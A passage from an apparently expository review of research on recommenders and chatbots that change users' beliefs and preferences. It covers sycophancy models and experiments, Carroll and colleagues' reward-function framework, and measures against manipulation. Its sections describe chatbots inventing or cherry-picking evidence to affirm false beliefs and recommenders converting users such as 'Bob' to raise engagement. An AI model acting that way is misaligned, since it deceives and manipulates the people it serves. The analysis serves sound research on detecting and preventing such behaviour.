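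We calculated how much each remedy lowers the value of the recommendations, summed over all 210 viewers, at the 10 per cent mark, where a creator is as likely to stay as to leave. The total starts at 189, and losing Creator 2, which the remedies are meant to prevent, would lower it by 7. The minimum share lowers it by 24.4, over three times as much, and the minimum opportunity lowers it by about 5.8, roughly the same amount. In this example, the case for either remedy therefore rests mostly on group 3's interests, and a platform that considers only the total has little reason to adopt one. De Pasquale and colleagues argue, however, that fairness can improve a platform's overall performance over time.

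A platform can meet an exposure target with less disruption to its recommendations if it does so over a week instead of at every moment. A simple controller compares the exposure each group of creators has had so far with what it should have had by then, and raises the scores of groups that are behind in proportion to the shortfall. A news site could then show more sport at weekends, when sports readers visit, and less on weekdays. Somebody still has to choose the target, which depends on effects that take months to appear.

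The framework covers both changes in opinion and the departure of creators, but no example combines them. De Pasquale and colleagues call their simulations intentionally simple and list the shortage of validated models among the main obstacles.

That scarcity matters because a remedy designed for the wrong model can fail or backfire. The polarisation example assumes that people move towards whatever they see, but if biased assimilation is the better rule, showing them the other side could harden their views. Davidson and Ye (2025) reach different advice in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, where they simulate viewers who like, dislike or ignore content and watch it for varying lengths of time. In their simulations, neutral content reduces polarisation when few viewpoints are available, and so does promoting content that is already popular. Their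 model has no creators who could leave, however, and in one that did, promoting popular content could drive out people like Creator 2.

Dean and colleagues warn that exact formulas make a remedy fragile, which is a reason to prefer simpler models that leave some formulas open. However, leaving formulas open can limit what a model predicts. In the clickbait paper, the prediction that clickbait and quality go together needs only general assumptions, such as that viewers dislike clickbait, but the comparisons between ranking rules, which a designer would want most, depend on specific formulas. Leaving a formula open also doesn't help if the model has the direction of an effect wrong.

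### A chatbot that agrees too much

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to affirm what the user believes, whether or not it is true. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of people who, during long conversations with chatbots, became convinced of outlandish ideas, such as that they had made a fundamental discovery in mathematics. In February 2026, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* whether sycophancy could lead even someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence to such beliefs.

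In their model, the user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to their current belief. Someone who is 60 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 60 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects two pieces of evidence, each of which points towards the truth with a probability of 60 per cent.
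3. With probability $\pi$, the chatbot picks the reply that most raises the user's belief in the stated opinion, even if it has to invent the evidence. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random.
4. The user updates their belief by the rules of probability.

This model fits Dean and colleagues' definition. The belief is the user's internal state, the reply is the input, the fourth step is the state update, and the first step is the measurement equation that turns a belief into a statement. The chatbot's side is simpler because the chatbot responds to the latest statement and learns nothing between rounds.

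A simplified calculation of our own shows how the belief grows. Suppose the user starts with a belief of 0.6 in something false, repeats it five times, and gets five validating replies. A user who trusts the chatbot takes each reply as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, meaning that it is 1.5 times as probable if the belief is true as if it is false. The odds start at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and grow by a factor of 1.5 each time:

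$$1.5 \times 1.5^5 \approx 11.4, \qquad \text{belief} = \frac{11.4}{12.4} \approx 0.92$$

In the full model the user sometimes voices the other opinion, which a sycophantic chatbot also validates. Even if the chatbot is always sycophantic, only about a quarter of conversations that start at 0.6 would begin with five such rounds in a row. Other conversations drift towards the truth, so users end up polarised.

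For each value of $\pi$, Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds with users who started out 50 per cent sure of the falsehood. They counted how often a user became at least 99 per cent sure of it, and compared this with the very low rate for an impartial chatbot. They also tested two remedies: stopping the chatbot from inventing evidence, and telling users that it may be sycophantic. A naive user assumes the chatbot is impartial, while an informed user knows how it picks its replies and tries to infer $\pi$.

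| Chatbot | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence | Above the impartial rate from $\pi = 0.1$, reaching 50% at $\pi = 1$ | Much lower, but above the impartial rate for $\pi$ from 0.1 to 0.5; declines from 0.6 |
| Reports only true evidence | Lower, but still above the impartial rate from $\pi = 0.1$ | Lower than for naive users, but above the impartial rate from $\pi = 0.2$ |

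A truthful chatbot can still mislead by choosing which truths to mention. It is more dangerous to informed users than a chatbot that invents evidence because, according to Chandra and colleagues, selective truths leave fewer signs of sycophancy.

The naive user is "ideal" only in the narrow sense of reasoning perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot. Informed users don't make that assumption, and the effect on them is necessarily small. By a standard result about likelihood ratios, a user who knows the chatbot's strategy and starts at even odds has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99 per cent sure of the falsehood, averaged over the values of $\pi$ the user considered possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even small rates could affect many people when a chatbot has a billion users.

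They estimate $\pi$ at 50 to 70 per cent for leading chatbots, based on tests of whether a chatbot changes its answer when a user disagrees. The chatbots switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 per cent of cases in those tests, so the estimate of $\pi$ is a loose guide to how often chatbots support false beliefs.

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, June 2026) models the combined effect of a chatbot's tendency to echo the user and the user's liking for flattery. In the simplest case, the user's scepticism prevails as long as the product of these two quantities stays below a threshold. Above it, beliefs settle at one of two extremes and become hard to shift. Under this model, a company could aim to get below the threshold, whereas in Chandra and colleagues' model even mild sycophancy does some harm to naive users. For their informed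 users, a partial reduction in sycophancy could increase the harm. Cutting $\pi$ from 0.9 to 0.5 would make a chatbot that invents evidence more misleading, because its sycophancy would be harder to detect. Ghosh and colleagues recommend trusted outside evidence, and they too find that a chatbot that cherry-picks true facts is harder to counter. They have no data from people, so there is no evidence yet to favour their threshold over the gradual effect in Chandra and colleagues' model.

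### How people responded

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, derived and tested a similar prediction. If a chatbot picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis, and the user treats them as a fair sample, the user grows more confident without getting closer to the truth.

Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many other rules fit, including "increase by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated a hypothesis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the later sequences.

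| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The confidence results fit the prediction well, but the evidence on discovery is more mixed. The planned comparison between sequences that fit the hypothesis and sequences that contradicted it found no significant difference. The large gap between random sequences and the uninstructed chatbot was significant, but Batista and Griffiths hadn't planned that comparison. In the random group, 16.1 per cent of people also dropped out before the final rating, against 1.8 per cent of those whose sequences fit their hypothesis. Most people in the random group lost confidence in their first guess without finding the right rule, so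 three rounds of random sequences mainly produced doubt.

In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants' thinking but had no instructions on choosing sequences, and 11.8 per cent found the rule. Participants don't seem to have done worse with praise alone than with the uninstructed chatbot, which suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the tone. Choosing sequences that fit a participant's hypothesis is close to what Chandra and colleagues' truthful chatbot does, because those sequences also obeyed the real rule. But three rounds of a number puzzle, with nothing at stake, can't show whether beliefs spiral over weeks of conversation.

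In a smaller experiment with a more realistic task, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (*Invisible Saboteurs*, 2025) had 24 students who were new to machine learning repair faulty programs with two chatbots, one instructed to be sycophantic. With the sycophantic chatbot, the students' misconceptions persisted and they achieved about 5 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 49 per cent with the other. The sycophantic chatbot also answered questions containing a misconception less accurately, so the gap reflects bad advice as well as agreement.

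Afterwards, 17 of the 24 hadn't noticed the sycophancy. This is a problem for informing users as a remedy, because the informed user in Chandra and colleagues' model is very good at detecting sycophancy. Real people who have read a warning are probably between the naive and the informed user.

Dean and colleagues look to public policy when companies won't act themselves. Mandatory warnings are one example, and a model predicts that they would help but not solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues therefore recommend reducing sycophancy directly. A company may hesitate to do this, since an earlier experiment cited by Batista and Griffiths found that people rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use a sycophantic AI again. Companies do sometimes act, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model for being too sycophantic. Bo and colleagues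 recount that OpenAI traced the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That sycophancy was obvious enough to cause a public incident, but companies face much less pressure to fix sycophancy that most users don't notice.

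## Deciding what a system should aim at when it can change what people want

A model that predicts how recommendations will change somebody doesn't show whether the change is good. Dean and colleagues write very little about this. They warn about unintended manipulation, and they note that when preferences shift, even through boredom, a recommender may end up optimising something other than its intended goal. They don't propose a goal that would avoid either problem. Other researchers make the fuller argument about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want. They include Micah Carroll, whom Dean and colleagues thank for insights into models of changing preferences.

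### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Most alignment methods train a system to maximise a single reward function, a rule that scores each action by how well it suits the user. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what such a system should do when the user's preferences change, and when the system itself can change them.

They state the problem as a Dynamic Reward MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions, has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions:

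$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad \text{reward} = R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The first part plays the same role as the state update in a formal interaction model. The second part is new and gives each cognitive state its own reward function, which can score any action, including those the system takes while the person is in a different state. For example, a sober person can judge what a bartender should do once that person is drunk. The definition doesn't specify which state's reward function should count.

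In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. By Bob's original standard, each act of influence scores −100 and doing nothing scores +10. By the standard he holds as a conspiracy theorist, influence scores +100 and doing nothing −100. Over three steps, the totals are:

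| Policy | By Bob's original standard | By his changed standard | By his standard at each moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always influence | −300 | +300 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +30 | −300 | +30 |

No policy is best by both standards. The last column is roughly what a recommender maximises when engineers use reinforcement learning to train it on clicks. By that measure, constant influence loses 100 points once, for converting Bob, and gains 100 at every later step, for a total of $100(H-2)$ over $H$ steps. Inaction scores $10H$. Inaction scores higher over two steps, by 20 to 0, but influence scores higher over three or more. If Bob's original objection were ten times as strong, influence would still score higher from 13 steps on.

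The argument that the system should convert Bob because he gains more than he loses assumes that the two Bobs' scores are on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which this reasoning overrides a preference shared by a person's earlier and later selves. Before the influence, the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Afterwards, the scores are 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but a system that maximises moment-by-moment approval will influence the person at every step except the last, because every score is higher in the changed state.

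The numbers in Bob's case also fit a very different situation. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she feels energised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, though Carroll and colleagues note that the nudge may be paternalistic. The two cases are mathematically identical, so no rule based only on the mathematics can allow one and forbid the other.

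### Eight notions of alignment

One remedy is to learn what Bob wants at the start and keep serving that. This works if the system learns his preferences before he encounters conspiracy theories. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and if he drifts back to his old views, it will convert him again. Retraining may not help, because by then Bob is asking for more conspiracy theories.

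Serving initial preferences can also change people in ways they come to hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition turns him into a poet who dislikes being one, and then keeps encouraging him because his former self wanted it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, and find a weakness in each.

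| Notion | What the system aims for | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Approval at each moment, by the person's standard at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Approval of the whole course of events by the person at the end | Ignores earlier objections; converts Bob even over one step |
| Initial reward | Approval by the person's standard at the start | Locks in early preferences; makes Derek a poet |
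| Natural shifts reward | Approval by the standards the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their standards; still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only from policies that leave the person's standards to develop as they would have anyway | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Approval of the next step only | Still allows influence that pays at once; makes the system less capable |
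| Privileged reward | Approval by one standard that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the standard, and serving it can still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | A policy at least as good as inaction by every standard the person could come to hold, with no such policy better by one standard and as good by the rest | Often permits only inaction |

Existing training methods resemble some of these objectives. Companies usually train chatbots on people's judgements of finished answers, which is close to the final-reward objective, and a chatbot can get a good judgement by flattering the person.

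Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows some influence. If Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher, and every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, an assistant may encourage either career. But under this rule, any self the system could create can veto its influence, including selves that only manipulation would produce. The rule could forbid a lesson in checking sources that Bob would welcome today, because a conspiracy-minded Bob who might never exist would hate it.

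Another option is to keep the objective and shorten the planning horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up its reward. This rules out influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out, and influence that doesn't increase the total reward within it, like Bob's conversion over two steps. It doesn't stop influence that increases reward immediately, and it can leave later losses out of the total. Clickbait gets a click now but makes viewers distrust the recommendations later, so a longer horizon can discourage it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

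It can also be hard to tell how short a system's horizon is. Suppose a recommender picks only the next video, choosing the one with the longest predicted viewing session. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, if the company keeps retraining the prediction on sessions the recommender produced, the system ends up with the same policy as one that plans the whole session.

### Does a better model make manipulation easier?

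Dean and colleagues recommend that engineers include the user's internal state, and how it updates, in the models and simulators they use for reinforcement learning. Bob's case shows that this can be risky if the system's objective stays the same. A planner that treated his preferences as fixed would calculate a reward of −100 for showing him any conspiracy theory, so it would never show him one. If engineers gave the same planner the correct rule for how Bob changes but kept its objective, it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Dean and colleagues don't raise this risk when they discuss their proposal.

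Carroll and colleagues answer a similar worry about their own framework. Advertisers and political campaigns already influence people, and anyone who wants an AI system to push people in a chosen direction can simply reward it for doing so. They argue that preventing unwanted influence is harder and requires a model of it. Leaving influence out of the model offers weak protection, since a system that learns by trial and error can still discover ways of influencing people that increase its reward. This is a good answer about deliberate manipulators, but it is less reassuring about a company that installs a more accurate simulator of its users and keeps maximising watch time.

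*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, an overlapping team, contains some evidence on both sides. The team trained a neural network on records of what recommenders showed and what users chose. Given an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices, the network estimates how users' preferences would change under a recommender that has not yet been deployed. It can also simulate users while a new recommender is trained.

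To discourage unwanted shifts, the researchers gave some recommenders a reward with three equal parts. The first is ordinary engagement. The other two are the engagement the same choices would have brought under users' initial preferences and under the preferences they would have developed "naturally". A recommender that changes people a lot does badly on the last two. The table shows how five recommenders did with simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers knew.

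| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty, trained on the network | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty, trained on the network | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

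The penalty works in this setting, though it reduces engagement by 30 per cent when the recommender trains directly on the simulated users. The high sums are weaker evidence than they seem, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise that sum. In the last two rows, which matter most for the worry about manipulation, the same network trained both recommenders. Without the penalty, it produced a recommender that served users' initial preferences even worse than the one trained directly on the users. An accurate enough model could therefore serve manipulation or protection, depending on the objective. A company would have to accept less engagement to use it for protection.

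The network was also least accurate for the unpenalised recommender in the fourth row, where an auditor would most need an accurate estimate. It estimated the sum at 7.17, more than twice the true 3.36, while its estimate for the penalised recommender was nearly right (15.15 against 15.52). It still ranked the two correctly, but an auditor who relied on it and set a pass mark of 5 would have approved the manipulative recommender. One possible reason for the error is that manipulation takes users into states that are rare in the records.

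These results all come from a simulation that the researchers designed to reward manipulation. They say that real users probably change in more complicated ways, and that real settings may not reward manipulation as the simulation did.

The penalty also needs a baseline for which changes are acceptable. Using people's initial preferences penalises every change, including welcome ones. Ideally, the researchers would use "natural" change, meaning how preferences would develop if people could see and consider all available content. Since nobody can observe that, they instead use how preferences change under a recommender that picks content at random.

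A random feed is hardly neutral, though. Under the mere-exposure rule, if each video moves a viewer's taste a tenth of the way towards it, 20 random videos would on average move that taste 88 per cent of the way to the catalogue's average. If the catalogue is mostly clickbait, a taste for clickbait counts as natural. A platform could also change the baseline by changing its catalogue.

### Making the change itself the target

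Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want and that this influence isn't bad in itself. They propose that alignment should target how people's preferences change over time. Their framework divides a person's preferences into several layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The system tries to improve the person's estimated well-being, but it may only use policies that meet five conditions.

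- Inner coherence: conflict between the layers, added up over time, stays below a limit. A platform could compare how long people want to spend on it with how long they actually spend, though identity and values would be harder to measure.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, the person doesn't regret the course of events too much. A survey could ask about this.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences don't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a baseline policy. A randomised experiment could estimate the difference, given a good measure of preferences.
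- Epistemic integrity: errors in the factual beliefs that shape the person's preferences don't grow on average. Researchers could test this with questions that have well-established answers.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the estimate of what a person wants, the more the system should keep their options open. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this condition, so it is the furthest from measurement.

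Epistemic integrity looks like the most practical of the five. A sycophantic chatbot that made users more confident in a falsehood would fail it, and a test before and after use could show this. Asking users about reflective endorsement is just as easy, but Bob would pass that test after being converted, for the same reason that final reward fails.

Much therefore depends on bounded influence, but its formula can miss changes in what people want. It compares the average preference under the system with the average under the baseline. If a recommender is equally likely to push an undecided viewer to either political extreme, the average stays in the middle and the measured influence is zero. Comparing the full distributions of preferences would fix this. The problem with the formula for inner coherence is that it counts all of a person's inner conflict, including conflict the system did not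 cause.

The conditions can also conflict, since correcting a conspiracy theorist's false beliefs might change his preferences by more than bounded influence allows. Kanwal and Tran recognise that the right baseline varies. For an educational system it might be a human tutor, and they think a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They criticise ParetoUD for recommending inaction too often, but their own conditions avoid this only once somebody has chosen the baseline, the limits and the measures of distance. They leave those choices open and report no experiments.

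### A personalised chatbot with a fixed picture of its user

Two months before the paper with Dean, Leqi and three co-authors published a method for adapting chatbots to individuals. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has people compare pairs of answers and trains the chatbot to give more answers like the preferred ones. It assumes that everyone has the same preferences. Their paper, *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), shows that this assumption turns training into a majority vote, which people with unusual preferences lose.

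Their alternative, Personalized RLHF, represents each user $i$ by a set of numbers, $e_i = e_0 + o_i$, where $e_0$ is common to everyone and $o_i$ is the user's own offset. Another version represents each user as a weighted mix of a limited number of typical users. The software places these numbers, along with any description the user has given, in front of the user's prompt. Training adjusts the numbers and the language model together. A new user gets $e_0$ until there is feedback to learn from.

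In one test, Li and colleagues simulated ten annotators, three of whom always chose the shorter of two summaries. The model learned to give empty answers to those three. The researchers count this as correct because, under their rule, shorter was always better. But a real person who picks the shorter summary presumably still wants a summary, so a system can fit someone's recorded choices perfectly and still miss what they want, even if their preferences never change.

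The method also did well on a collection of real conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries. Its answers won or tied in 62 to 66 per cent of 76 comparisons against a model that was given the same user descriptions but trained in the standard way. GPT-4o judged the answers by playing the part of each user.

The numbers in $e_i$ don't depend on time. They come from a fixed set of past comparisons, and the method doesn't model how the chatbot's answers change them. If months of flattering answers gave somebody a taste for flattery, the numbers would stay the same until the company retrained the system. Retraining would then record the new taste, but not that the chatbot had produced it. An assistant that kept the numbers fixed over a long period would be serving initial preferences, which risks lock-in.

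A formal interaction model of the same chatbot would need a rule for how each answer changes $e_i$, and data on the same people over a long enough period to estimate that rule. The 1,500 people had about five conversations each, which is probably too few to reveal a lasting change.
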